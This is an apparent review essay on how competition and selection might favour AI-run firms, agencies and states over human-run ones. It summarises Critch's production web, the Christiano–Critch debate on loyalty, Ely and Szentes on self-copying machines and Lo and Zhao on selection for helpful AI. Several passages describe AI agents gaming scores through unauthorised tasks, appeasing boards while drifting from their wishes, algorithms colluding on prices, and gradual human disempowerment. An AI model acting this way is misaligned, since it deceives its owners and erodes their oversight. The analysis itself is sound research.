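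Selection between firms also depends on how much they differ. If every AI-run firm in an industry rented the same model, selection could act only on the remaining differences, such as their instructions or data. Competition between developers, whose customers include rival firms, would select among the models themselves. A developer might prosper with a model that raised its customers' profits on average but weakened competition between them.

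Group selection favours cooperation inside the group, which may not help anyone outside it. The loyalty that makes agents share information with one another could also make them better at hiding it from customers.

### Rules that restrain competition inside a firm

Harré studies organisations where people and AI systems both make decisions. He proposes rules based on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources. Her principles include monitoring, penalties that start small and increase, and giving the people affected a say in changing the rules. In his account, these rules limit harmful competition within a group while leaving room to experiment.

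Harré illustrates them with the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners serve one year each if both cooperate and two years each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves three years. Whatever one prisoner does, the other saves a year by defecting. Harré adds a penalty of λ × k years, where k is the number of times that player has defected before. Once the penalty exceeds one year, cooperating gives the shorter sentence. With λ at 0.4, a player with three past defections would serve an extra 1.2 years for the next one, which is more than the year saved by defecting.

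Rules can spread or disappear by selection. In Harré's model, the share of organisations using a particular set of rules follows the replicator equation and depends on the performance the rules produce minus the cost of running them. A monitoring system that raises output by 5% and costs 6% to run will therefore become less common, even though agents behave better under it. AI could make monitoring cheaper, which would let firms keep rules that used to cost too much.

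Harré also expands the within-group part of the Price equation into separate terms for people, AI systems and their interaction. The interaction terms pair one side's success with the other side's performance. They depend on which people work with which AI systems, because averaged over every possible pair they come to exactly zero. The standard way of splitting a mixed group produces a different third term:

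q × (1 − q) × (difference in average w) × (difference in average z)

Here q is the fraction of members who are people, and the differences are between people and AI systems. This term is useful for studying displacement because it measures how a firm's behaviour changes when AI systems take over work from people who behave differently. If the AI systems are more cooperative and are gaining share, cooperation in the firm rises even if no member changes its behaviour.

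Harré describes an Amazon scheduling system that gave workers shifts less than eight hours apart. The schedules complied with company policy, but absences and safety incidents increased, and workers protested. Amazon eventually abandoned the system, and Harré treats this as selection against bad rules. But Amazon itself survived, and the case shows that people inside a firm can force a correction before competitors do. A firm with no human staff would need another way to detect such a mistake.

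### When people let AI do the work

A firm that is good at copying its best methods can still be poor at finding better ones. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models this trade-off among people who use AI for creative work. Some use it as a complement, asking for suggestions but doing most of the work themselves, while others use it as a substitute and let it do most of the work.

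In each generation, everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person they can find. A typical learner falls short of that person by α, the average learning error, and β sets how widely the results vary. Most people do worse than their model, but in a large and varied group a few do better, and the next generation learns from them. In a group of N people, the new best is typically this far above the old one:

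β × ln(N) − α

AI reduces both α and β, and it reduces them more when used as a substitute than as a complement. In one comparison, α is 20% lower and β is 5% lower for complement users, while both are 50% lower for substitute users. Suppose that without AI α is 5 and β is 1, and each group has 1,000 members.

| Use of AI | Typical learner compared with the old best | Typical new best compared with the old best |
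| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 below | 1.9 above |
| Complement | 4 below | 2.6 above |
| Substitute | 2.5 below | 1.0 above |

If everyone belongs to one population, they all learn from the same best person. Substitute users do best on average, so others copy their way of using AI until it takes over. If the groups are separate, each depends on its own best member, and the complement group improves faster. In the simulation with these reductions, the median member of the substitute group was ahead until the complement group overtook it after 18 generations.

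Zhong and colleagues then let people in different groups copy one another's use of AI. They divided 1,000 people into three groups, one with no AI users, one with a few complement users and one with a few substitute users. In one run, where people looked for someone to copy within their own group 85% of the time, complement use spread to all three groups. In a larger set of runs with other settings, it spread only when people looked within their own group more than about 90% of the time. When they looked outside it more often, substitute use took over before the benefits of variety had time to appear.

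These groups are made up of people who use AI, so the closest parallel is not an AI-run firm but a human-run or mixed firm deciding how much of its creative work to hand over to AI. Such a firm would find it hard to maintain the boundary it needs, because staff change jobs, read the same advice and buy the same software. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their model has little direct empirical support, and that AI could speed up each round of learning enough to offset the loss of variety.

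AI-run firms could also offset it by running many copies. If AI copies did the learning themselves, with α and β halved as for substitute users, a million copies would typically raise the best result by 4.4 per generation, compared with 2.6 for the complement group. The gain is larger because ln(N) doubles when N rises from a thousand to a million. But this assumes that the copies' attempts vary independently, and if they all tried the same idea, a million copies would achieve about as much as one.

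### Ideas that no longer need human hosts

Culture has so far depended on people to carry it, which limits how much harm an idea can do to those who believe it. In 1856, a prophecy persuaded many of the Xhosa people of southern Africa to destroy their grain and kill about 400,000 cattle. Around 40,000 people starved, and the belief collapsed along with the communities that had acted on it.

Some researchers who study how people might gradually lose influence to AI argue that this limit could disappear. They compare ideas to germs. A germ that kills its hosts too quickly spreads poorly, but one that spreads mainly in one species can be deadly to another without hurting its own transmission. If ideas came to spread mainly among AI systems, their success would no longer depend on people surviving. In a harmless early case in 2024, Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, apparently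 because of an old joke on Reddit. A journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it, and AI systems then cited the article to support the suggestion.

The argument shows only that a check on harmful ideas would be weaker, not that those ideas would win. There is no particular reason to expect an idea that doesn't depend on people to harm them. People would still choose what to buy and believe, and could avoid ideas that had visibly harmed their neighbours. Defenders reply that culture shapes what people want, so having money or a vote gives them limited protection.

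A management method that exhausts managers will eventually damage a human-run firm that adopts it. An AI-run firm has no managers to exhaust, so the same method could spread among such firms as long as they could replace the staff who left. A practice whose harms drive away customers would still put either kind of firm at a disadvantage.

### Too few competitors

The economist Robin Hanson worries about a lack of competition between groups. He thinks company cultures have improved because companies compete and the worse ones disappear. In his view, whole societies once went through a similar process but no longer do, because local cultures merged into national ones and national elites now share something close to a single global culture. Wealth and peace also let societies survive whatever their norms.

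Hanson calls the result cultural drift and blames it for falling birth rates, among other things. He compares it to the decline of past empires, which rose and fell over roughly 300 years, often apparently because their norms decayed from within. His use of "drift" covers steady trends, such as a move towards short-term thinking, as well as chance changes. But chance would matter more with only a few large cultures, as it does in an industry with only a few firms.

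Hanson's diagnosis is hard to test because we have only one world to observe, and falling birth rates have many other possible causes. Some of his readers think cultural rivalry is growing, as nationalism revives and major powers promote incompatible values. Still, his reasoning doesn't depend on whether people or machines carry the culture, and he expects that AI capable of doing most jobs would have the same problem.

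While the giant AI firm in Imas and colleagues' model was growing, it would lose business to rivals when it made mistakes. Once it supplied the whole market, it could keep a wasteful practice for decades, because it would have no rivals doing better without that practice. Among ordinary companies, those with little experience of competition, such as former monopolists, have tended to fail more often. An AI firm could try to avoid this problem by running its divisions in different ways and comparing the results, but its owner would have to decide what counted as success instead of leaving that to the market.

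## What selects between government agencies, armies and states?

Most public agencies, like monopolies, have no rivals. People can't switch to a cheaper passport office, and the legislature that funds an agency may not know what its work should cost. An AI-run passport office could issue passports at half the usual cost without taking any applicants from a human-run one. The market argument therefore doesn't apply to agencies, and other pressures decide which of them open, close or change.

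### How often agencies close

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman, in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), found that 27 of the US federal agencies that existed in 1923, about 15%, had disappeared by 1973. At that rate, about 0.3% a year, half of all agencies would last more than 200 years.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, points out that Kaufman's method favoured durable agencies because it missed any that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. Lewis followed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and 251 of them had closed by the end of 1997 (59%, though Lewis reports 62%). The data cover 6,550 agency-years, so about 3.8% closed each year, roughly twelve times Kaufman's rate. Most other estimates are lower. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017) report an average of about 1.5% a year in their review of the research in *Organizational Demography*.

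The figures differ partly because researchers disagree about what counts as closing. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, a new Surface Transportation Board took over its remaining work. Lewis counts an agency as closed if its name, location and functions all change, even if many of its staff stay on. Some researchers count a change of name alone, while others count only agencies that cease to exist in any form.

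A legislature could abolish a human-run agency and give its duties to an AI-run successor. This would be replacement if the successor counted as a new organisation, and conversion if it did not.

### Elections, failures, budgets and courts

Agencies often close because their opponents win an election. Republicans promised to abolish the Bureau of Mines and did so in 1995 after gaining control of Congress. In the 1950s, the Eisenhower administration closed the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, whose cotton price forecasts had angered some members of Congress. An AI-run forecasting office could be closed for similar reasons, even if its forecasts were accurate.

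Lewis finds that political turnover is one of the main causes of agency closure. Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* reports that he also found that small agencies and those created by executive order were more likely to disappear, and that closures more than doubled in wartime. A small AI-run agency created by executive order would therefore be easy for the next president to abolish.

Performance matters too, but politicians learn about it slowly. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) models a politician who judges an agency by its failures, which are rare, and who can't easily reverse a decision to close it. Suppose a good agency has a serious failure once every 20 years on average and a bad one once every five, and a new agency is equally likely to be either. After five years without a failure, the chance that the agency is good has risen only from 50%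 to 68%. After five years with two failures, the chance that it is bad is 88%.

A politician in this position does best to wait for evidence before closing an agency. In the US data, the risk of closure peaks about five years after an agency opens. If several AI-run agencies used the same model, a failure at one would count as evidence against all of them.

Carpenter and Lewis also find that agencies are less likely to close when the government's deficit is high. Closing an agency costs money at first, since the government has to pay off staff and set up a replacement. Tight budgets might therefore protect human-run agencies from closure while pushing them to cut staff and give AI systems more of the work.

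Boin and colleagues studied independent US federal agencies between 1933 and 2011 and found that those which adapted before the legislature required it were less likely to survive. Resisting change was no safer, and the best strategy was to follow changes in the law. If the same holds for AI, most agencies will do best to convert when legislators tell them to, whatever the technology can already do.

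Courts can also stop an agency from using an automated system, however cheap or accurate it is. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped the government from using SyRI, a system that estimated people's risk of committing welfare fraud, because the law authorising it didn't adequately protect people's privacy.

### Why agencies copy one another

DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, a paper first published in 1983, ask why organisations in the same field become so alike. They call the process isomorphism, and argue that the state and the professions now drive it more than market competition does. They describe three kinds:

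- **Coercive isomorphism** comes from political influence and the need for legitimacy. For example, a finance ministry might approve budgets only for agencies that use AI.
- **Mimetic isomorphism** is a response to uncertainty. A housing department that doesn't know what to do about AI might copy whatever a well-regarded department has done.
- **Normative isomorphism** comes from the professions. Officials who took the same courses are likely to recommend the same system.

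DiMaggio and Powell argue that these processes make it easier for organisations to deal with one another but don't necessarily make them more efficient. This is especially likely in government, where results are hard to measure. Nobody knows exactly how many crimes a police force has prevented, so another force that copies its methods is mostly relying on its reputation, and the copying serves its purpose if legislators approve.

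Imitation of this kind can spread a form as quickly as a real advantage would. Suppose each human-run agency looks at another agency, chosen at random, β times a year, and converts if that agency is AI-run. The AI-run share p then changes at the rate

dp/dt = β × p × (1 − p)

This is the replicator equation with the rate of imitation in place of the selection coefficient. If β is 0.5, so that each agency looks at another every two years, the AI-run share goes from 1% to 50% in about nine years. AI-run agencies don't have to perform any better for this to happen, and could even perform slightly worse as long as nobody noticed. A rapid rise in their share would therefore be poor evidence that they worked well. To find out whether they did, researchers would have to compare the agencies' results before and after they converted.

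The same habit could keep people in charge. If every respected agency requires an official to sign each decision, a new agency will probably require this too.

Copying can also be superficial. Boxenbaum's *Isomorphism diffusion and decoupling* describes organisations that claim to have changed but carry on as before, because the change they are pressed to make would harm their efficiency. An agency could announce that AI now makes its decisions while its staff still make them. It could also employ an official who signs every AI decision unread, which would make it formally human-run even though AI made the decisions.

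### How war and trade thinned out rival forms of rule

Unlike agencies, states have rivals, and many have lost their independence to them. The sociologist Charles Tilly estimated that Europe had about 200 political units in 1500 and as few as 25 in 1918. The number fell by about 0.5% a year on average, a slower rate than most studies find for agency closures.

Tilly argued that war favoured large states, according to *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023). A large state could pay for a bigger army, win territory and use its resources to fight the next war, while a state that lost territory became an easier target. Sweden took so much from the German lands it conquered in the Thirty Years' War that it hardly needed to raise taxes at home. Alliances and arms build-ups among the other states kept this process from ending in a single empire.

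Other researchers dispute how much of this was due to war. Scott Abramson found that the average state (measured on a logarithmic scale) became smaller between 1100 and 1790, and that larger states were more likely to disappear. Others point to royal marriages and inheritance, which could merge two kingdoms without a battle. Cederman and colleagues matched records of wars to changes in borders between 1490 and 1790. They found that war contributed a lot to the growth of the great powers, but they saw little sign that conquest alone drove the process.

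War between states of the same type determines only which of them survive. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, asks why one type, the territorial state, had displaced city-states and leagues of trading cities by about 1650, even though both had done well at first.

In *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors*, Spruyt attributes the success of territorial states mostly to trade and trust, and rejects the familiar claim that size and skill at war made the nation-state the natural successor to feudalism. A king with undisputed authority over a territory could standardise its coins, weights and measures, which made trade cheaper and helped to pay for armies. He could also make his subjects keep an agreement. A league of cities often couldn't, because it was unclear who spoke for the members and any of them might ignore what the league had promised. Rulers of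 states therefore preferred to deal with other states. Members of leagues and city-states switched their allegiance to territorial states or copied them, so states spread by converting their rivals as well as replacing them, much as in cultural group selection.

Other governments would also have to decide whether to trust an AI-run government. They might refuse to sign treaties with it if a software update could reverse its policy overnight, or prefer it to a human-run government if its AI systems kept agreements more reliably than politicians do.

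### When rivalry forces a government's hand

States now seldom disappear through conquest. Schenoni, in *Bringing War Back In*, observes that both winners and losers survive today's wars. Rivalry can still change states, but mostly because existing governments adopt whatever they fear their rivals will use against them.

Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested whether competition between states speeds up the adoption of technology. They studied the spread of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, across nearly 160 countries over 200 years. Most countries import their technology, and industries that stand to lose from it press their governments to keep it out. Milner and Solstad argue that giving in to those industries is more dangerous when there is a threat from abroad. They take competition between states to be stronger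 when power is less concentrated in a few of them, and countries did adopt new technologies faster at those times.

Some scholars of technology hold that military and economic competition limits which technologies and institutions societies can keep. This view, called military–economic adaptationism, is more convincing for the whole system of states over a long period than for a single country over a few years. A country with friendly neighbours can refuse a useful weapon for a long time.

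How much a government gains from a military technology depends on how likely it is to fight. Suppose giving battlefield command to AI would cut a country's chance of losing a war from 50% to 30%. If the chance of a war in the next ten years is 5%, AI command lowers the overall chance of defeat by one percentage point. A government that thought AI command had a 3% chance of causing an accident as bad as defeat should keep its human commanders. If the chance of war were 50%, the gain would be ten points, and the same government would have a strong reason to accept the risk.

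Governments can't know these numbers, and armies can rarely test them. Between wars, an army is much like any other agency. It may adopt AI because an admired army has done so, and find out only in battle whether that was a mistake.

Milner and Solstad's evidence is also about using a technology, not letting it make decisions. An army can buy thousands of drones and still have officers choose every target. Some political scientists argue that general-purpose technologies such as electricity affect military strength late and largely through the wider economy. If AI follows that pattern, a country may at first gain more from using it in factories than in command posts.

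### States that need fewer people

Rulers who depended on their people for taxes, labour and military service had reasons to educate them and grant them rights. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could remove those reasons without a sudden seizure of power. If AI systems did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies' profits. If they did most of the policing and fighting, it would not need soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. If they drafted and interpreted the laws, fewer officials and judges could use their discretion to soften a harsh rule.

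The effect on taxes is the easiest to quantify. About 60% of US national income goes to workers. If a government taxes wages at 30%, a school programme that raises all wages by 10% would bring in extra tax worth 1.8% of national income. If wages made up only 10% of national income, the same programme would bring in 0.3%. A programme costing 1% of national income would pay for itself in the first case but lose money in the second, so the government would need another reason to fund it.

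Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which gets its revenue from oil or similar sources and tends to be less responsive to its citizens. They expect governments to adopt AI anyway, because rival states will and because it makes administration cheaper. Rulers may also like AI officials that never take bribes or build up power of their own, provided the rulers can control them. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI advice about which laws to pass and what existing laws meant.

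None of this requires an AI-run government. A human dictator with an AI army would also need less cooperation from the public. The state would still be human-run, but most people would have lost their influence over it.

Critics reply that people can lose relative power without becoming worse off. Many aristocrats remained comfortable as they lost influence during the industrial revolution, and retired people can live on savings and pensions because the law protects what they own. But people make and enforce that law, and the critics' opponents doubt that it would bind AI systems far more capable than people. They also expect AI systems to earn more from capital than people could, and so to end up owning most of it.

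Another objection is that Kulveit and colleagues view existing governments too favourably when they assume that states are now "fairly aligned" with what people want. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. If Gilens and Page are right, ordinary people have less influence to lose than Kulveit and colleagues assume, which also makes it harder for them to stop the process.

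The comparison with oil states also has limits. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, which suggests that established institutions can outlast a government's need for its citizens' taxes. But Norway still needs people to run its economy, courts and army, so it doesn't show what would happen if AI ran them instead.

### Decisions handed over and decisions kept

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister for public procurement and said it would make government contracts free of corruption. The title doesn't show who chooses the winning bids. Procurement would be AI-run if Diella chose them and officials only reviewed its choices afterwards. If officials still chose, the appointment would be an example of the superficial change that Boxenbaum describes.

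A government could also hand over approval in stages. Suppose a state let an AI system issue acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A doctor could approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review those for the next 400 after they were issued, and then check a weekly sample. In Fama and Jensen's terms, ratification would pass from the doctor to the AI system after the first 100 patients, and only monitoring would stay with a person. The state would remain human-run, since its officials would have decided what the AI system could do without prior approval.

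When US President Biden and Chinese President Xi met in Lima in November 2024, both affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's account of the meeting. For other military uses of AI, the account records only a call for prudent and responsible development.

Human control is harder to define for ordinary weapons. It could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that an officer sets the objective and can call off the attack. Neither country could easily check which rule the other followed, because the same drone can strike with or without an officer's approval. If a war seemed close and a few seconds might decide a battle, each side would have reason to suspect that the other had stopped waiting for its officers' approval.

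## Would the surviving organisations still serve people?

If AI-run organisations displaced human-run ones, people might lose little as long as the surviving organisations still paid their owners and sold customers what they wanted. But markets reward only what affects sales and costs. When Pilgrim and colleagues charged their simulated agents for every token, accuracy collapsed because careful work cost money and earned nothing. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether service to people could disappear from an economy in the same way.

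### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how automated companies could stop serving people without anyone intending it. In his story, software first advises managers and soon does their jobs. Companies that use it negotiate faster and close more deals, so the others must adopt it or fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities start trading mostly with one another, until the group, which Critch calls the "production web", needs nothing from any company outside it.

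People benefit for a while, because the companies sell goods very cheaply and give their former workers generous retirement packages. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and nobody can prove harm in court while consumers are doing well. Board members can no longer tell whether their own companies serve people or merely appease them. Eventually the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

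Critch retells the story in two other versions, one in which engineers lose their jobs before managers do and one in which banks automate to keep up. In the version with banks, countries with strict rules have to loosen them or lose business to laxer ones. Both versions end the same way because competitive pressure drives the process, whoever carries out each step, so shutting down one company or correcting one AI system would not stop it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* similarly argues that developers choose which AI traits to promote mostly according to what keeps them competitive, though Boudry and Friederich give more weight to customers and regulators.

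*Agent Bazaar* (2026) produced a small version of this trap in a simulation. Its AI-run sellers undercut one another until prices fell below unit cost, and many went bankrupt. Letting sellers see more of their rivals' prices could make the collapse worse. Sellers designed to keep their prices above cost helped, but they still failed in harder markets. But sellers that hold prices up can also hurt customers. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reviews studies in which independent pricing algorithms learned to collude on high prices.

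*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion than Critch. In its mathematical model of an economy, superintelligent agents that are more powerful than everyone else bring no economic benefit to people, or to weaker AI agents, in any equilibrium. The companies Critch describes at least supply people with cheap goods for years, and the giant AI firm in the model by Imas and colleagues also supplies them cheaply as long as competition keeps its prices close to its costs.

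### How much does loyalty cost?

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people want, replied to Critch that a loyal company could do nearly everything in the story. It could automate completely, join the same trading network, produce as efficiently as its rivals and hand the proceeds to its shareholders. Competition explains why companies would produce a lot, but not why their owners would stop receiving any of it. If the shareholders were running out of clean water, a loyal AI chief executive would spend company money to get them some.

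Critch answered that boards would give up the loyalty of their AI chief executives a little at a time. At first the AI meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to carry on without them, even after the AI warns that its decisions will suit the board less well. Every board would prefer a world in which all companies kept the meetings, but a company that kept them alone would fall behind its competitors. Antitrust law makes it harder for companies to agree on a slower pace.

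Christiano considers an AI system already disloyal if it keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board really wants. He would fix the AI system, while Critch would put more effort into helping companies and governments reach agreements.

Critch also warns against treating "almost perfectly loyal" as "loyal", since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This matters if each of a million decisions takes a company slightly further from its owners' wishes, but much less if the errors partly cancel out or the owners can correct them once a year.

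The central disagreement is about how much growth a company loses by being loyal. In Christiano's example, most people save 99% of their income, while one person saves only 95% and spends the rest on things they value. He estimates that this person's share of the economy falls by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If everyone earns the same return on their wealth, the share falls by a little under a third.

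The same calculation works for companies. If disloyal companies grow 10,000-fold and loyalty reduces the growth rate by a fraction k, loyal companies grow by a factor of 10,000^(1 − k) over the same period.

| Growth rate lost to loyalty | Growth of loyal companies | Size relative to disloyal companies that started equal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9,120-fold | 91% |
| 5% | 6,310-fold | 63% |
| 20% | 1,585-fold | 16% |
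| 50% | 100-fold | 1% |

Christiano has to assume a cost near the top of the table, while Critch has to assume either one near the bottom or a much longer period of growth. Neither has measured the cost. It probably depends on how often the company has to consult people. An AI system that understood its owners well could run a company for a year and then ask them how to spend the profits, which would cost almost nothing. But if the owners had to approve every contract while rivals closed deals in seconds, the company would lose most of its deals.

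A falling share also limits some purchases more than others. The owners of a company that had grown 1,585-fold could buy far more manufactured goods than before. But nobody can manufacture land, so if its price rose in line with the economy, owners with a sixth of their former share could afford only a sixth as much of it. Christiano points out that taxes already move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than these differences in saving would move the other way. Taxes might be harder to keep, though, if countries competed for automated companies as they do in Critch's story.

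Critch gives another reason to expect disloyal companies to win. The parts of rival companies that care only about production share a simple goal, so they might cooperate more easily than people with complicated values. Christiano questions this, because an American manufacturer that gave its know-how to a Chinese rival would lose business, and competition would select against it. Critch suggests that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less, but two loyal companies could make the same deal if it benefited both.

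Others in the discussion argued that a few governments control enough of the world economy to force a slowdown, and that loyal AI advisers would warn them in time. Critch was less confident, and in 2021 he estimated at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out.

Even companies completely loyal to their shareholders would not serve everyone. A company can raise its share price by polluting the town where its shareholders live. People who own no shares benefit from a company only through their wages and what they can afford to buy from it. If AI took their jobs, they would depend on public benefits or charity and might have less influence over the state that paid those benefits.

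### Machines that make machines

The idea that production could come to serve only more production also appears in a formal economic model. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which machines use electricity to make consumer goods and more machines. People decide how much electricity each machine gets, but the machine's software determines how its output is divided. Each machine first makes a set number of new machines, and the rest of its output is consumer goods. It copies its own software onto every machine it makes.

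In an example that fits their set-up, a machine lasts for one period and turns e units of electricity into 4e/(1 + e) units of output, and the economy has 100 units of electricity. People get the most consumer goods when there are 100 machines. Each machine then uses one unit of electricity to produce two units of output, of which one replaces the machine and the other goes to people, so people get 100 units in all. With 300 machines, each gets a third of a unit of electricity and produces only enough to replace itself, so people get nothing.

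Suppose a copying error creates a machine that makes 1.1 new machines and only 0.9 units of consumer goods. The outcome depends on what buyers can see.

If buyers can read the software perfectly, they can refuse to pay for machines of this type. A firm that owned one would pay 1 for electricity, the going price in the example, and sell consumer goods worth 0.9. It would lose money by running the machine, so it would leave it switched off and the line would die out. Ely and Szentes prove that pricing machines by their software in this way can keep the economy efficient, but not that a market would always arrive at such prices. A single price for all machines also balances supply and demand, and it lets the faulty line spread.

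If buyers can't read the software at all, every machine sells for the same price. In the example, a new machine is worth as much as a unit of consumer goods, so the firm does equally well with either. The faulty line grows by 10% a generation and goes from one machine in a million to 1% of all machines in about 97 generations. The only stable outcome is one in which machines make nothing but machines. Hadfield and Koh call this a stark failure of the theorem that competitive markets are efficient.

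Most real cases would fall in between, with buyers seeing an imperfect reading of how many copies a machine made. Ely and Szentes find that the economy still ends with no consumer goods unless the readings are perfect.

### Why small deviations escape

Let the reading be the true number of copies plus an error between −a and a. An honest machine makes one copy, so its reading is never above 1 + a. Buyers treat any reading that an honest machine could produce as normal, because almost all machines are honest. Suppose the market is as harsh as possible and scraps every machine with a higher reading. A machine that makes h copies then grows at least by the factor

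h × G(1 + a − h)

where G(x) is the probability that the error is no larger than x. At h = 1 the factor is exactly 1. If h rises slightly, the factor changes at the rate 1 − g(a), where g(a) is the probability density of the largest possible error. Ely and Szentes assume that this density fades continuously to zero at the edges. The rate is therefore 1, and a machine that makes slightly more than one copy outgrows the honest ones.

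The result depends on this assumption. Suppose errors never exceed 0.05, and a machine makes 1.0025 copies. If larger errors are steadily rarer up to that limit, the market catches this machine 0.125% of the time, less than the 0.25% it gains from extra copies, so its line grows by about 0.125% a generation. But if all errors up to 0.05 are equally likely, the market catches it 2.5% of the time, and its line shrinks.

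Measurement errors usually do become rarer as they get larger, so the assumption is reasonable. The more serious weakness is that Ely and Szentes show which outcome is stable, but not how long the economy takes to reach it. Growing by 0.125% a generation, the line would need about 7,400 generations to go from one machine in a million to 1% of the total. Halving the largest error would make the spread four times slower, so better monitoring could delay the final outcome considerably, even though it couldn't change it.

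The argument also assumes that the machines pass on their own software. If owners installed verified software on one new machine in 500, chosen at random, the line in this example would shrink instead of growing. The slightly faulty machine is as profitable as an honest one, so no single firm would gain by paying for this, and it would probably take a rule that applied to everyone. Today's AI-run shops get their models from a developer, and an agent that runs one shop can't change the model that runs the next. The assumption would fit better if AI systems built and trained their successors with little checking. Ely and Szentes cite the use of AI to train AI as an early case.

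Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a blog post about an earlier draft, suggests other changes to the model, such as letting costs rise as machines multiply, which would make it harder for them to keep copying themselves. The 2024 version already includes some of this by limiting electricity, but the machines still multiply until nothing is left for people. The post also suggests better contracts between people and machines. Contracts wouldn't affect the machines in this model, which follow a fixed rule whatever they earn, but they might affect AI agents that respond to incentives.

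### Can prices keep AI agents honest?

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) studies agents that do respond to incentives. Each firm's AI agent divides its computing power between useful work and an unauthorised task that earns it a score, such as passing a test without solving the problem. The agent's goals include both the firm's profit and the score. These goals never change, so nothing evolves in this model.

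Prices discourage the agents from diverting computing power away from useful work. When they divert more, firms need fewer workers to work alongside the AI, and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to do more of it.

Shared risk weakens this restraint. Pinter assumes that diversion makes a disaster more likely, and that the disaster would destroy part of firms' income but not affect the agents' scores. Suppose it would destroy half of all income. If diversion raises its probability from 10% to 40%, the share of profit that firms can expect to keep falls from 95% to 80%. Useful work is then worth about a sixth less to the agents, so they divert more, which raises the risk further. The same economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of diversion.

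Pinter asked leading AI models for realistic numbers. Their central estimates imply a single outcome with little diversion, while their pessimistic scenarios imply much greater losses. This is weak evidence, since it relies on AI systems to estimate how AI systems will behave. Pinter also finds that when every firm checks its agents more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the benefit of checking.

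All of this assumes that prices reflect what people want. Hadfield and Koh point out that they may not if AI agents also do the shopping. Unrelated mistakes by many shopping agents mostly cancel out, but if the agents all favour the same marketplace, or someone has learned to manipulate them, firms will produce what the agents choose rather than what people want. An AI-run shop could then beat its rivals by appealing to shopping agents while the people who paid for the goods grew less satisfied.

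### When does helping people pay?

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when natural selection would favour AI that helps people to its own detriment. The helpful systems would need an advantage that the others don't get. Making people richer or healthier wouldn't provide one, because AI systems that contributed nothing would benefit just as much from richer customers.

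Lo and Zhao find that shared failures can favour AIs that help people. In their model, a lineage is a group of AI copies with the same behaviour, such as a family of models. The copies share software and infrastructure, so one fault can disable them all. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* adds that such faults are hard to notice in advance, because copies that make the same mistake appear to confirm one another's answers. After a failure, people help to restore some of the copies. If people favour copies that have been helpful, then helping people makes a lineage more likely to survive.

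Each generation of AI, a cycle of training and use, lasts between three months and a year. A shared failure occurs with probability p per generation. In normal times, a copy that helps people gives up a fraction c of its growth. After a failure, people restore a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. The lineage can also restore itself, with a capacity equal to a fraction k of what people provide. Selection then favours lineages in which this share of the copies' activity helps people:

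p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + k)/(2s − 1)

No copies help if the result is negative, and all of them help if it is above 1. The term p/c is the value of the insurance. The rest is the protection that copies can get without helping, because people restore the wrong ones or because the lineage restores itself.

With a 2% chance of failure and a 10% cost of helping, the formula gives these shares:

| How often people favour the right copies (s) | AI can't restore itself | AI restores itself at 10% of human capacity |
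| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 20% | 10% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% |

Selection favours some help only if people are right more than about 85.5% of the time. Even if people are always right, selection stops favouring help once AI can restore itself at about 20% of human capacity. If people never restored unhelpful copies, a lineage that never helps and can't restore itself would die out in its first failure. But a lineage that always helps would grow about 5% more slowly per generation than one that helps 20% of the time.

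Rewards in normal times can have a much larger effect. Selection favours helping all the time if (2s − 1) × B is at least c, where s is the probability that people choose correctly, B is the reward and c is the growth a copy loses by helping, both as fractions of its normal growth. If people choose correctly 90% of the time and helping reduces growth by 10%, a reward of 12.5% is enough. Ordinary commerce works in much the same way when customers pay more for good service. Customers might be right only 60% of the time about harms they can't see, and the reward would then have to be 50%.

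Lo and Zhao assume that copies choose independently, so some help while others don't, but copies of the same model might all behave alike. If they did, at the same cost and failure rate, selection would favour either always helping or never helping. It would favour helping only if people were right at least 99.4% of the time. Even if people were never wrong, AI's capacity to restore itself could be no more than 0.6% of theirs. Insurance through restoration would therefore almost never work unless AI depended completely on people.

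### How dependence on people can end

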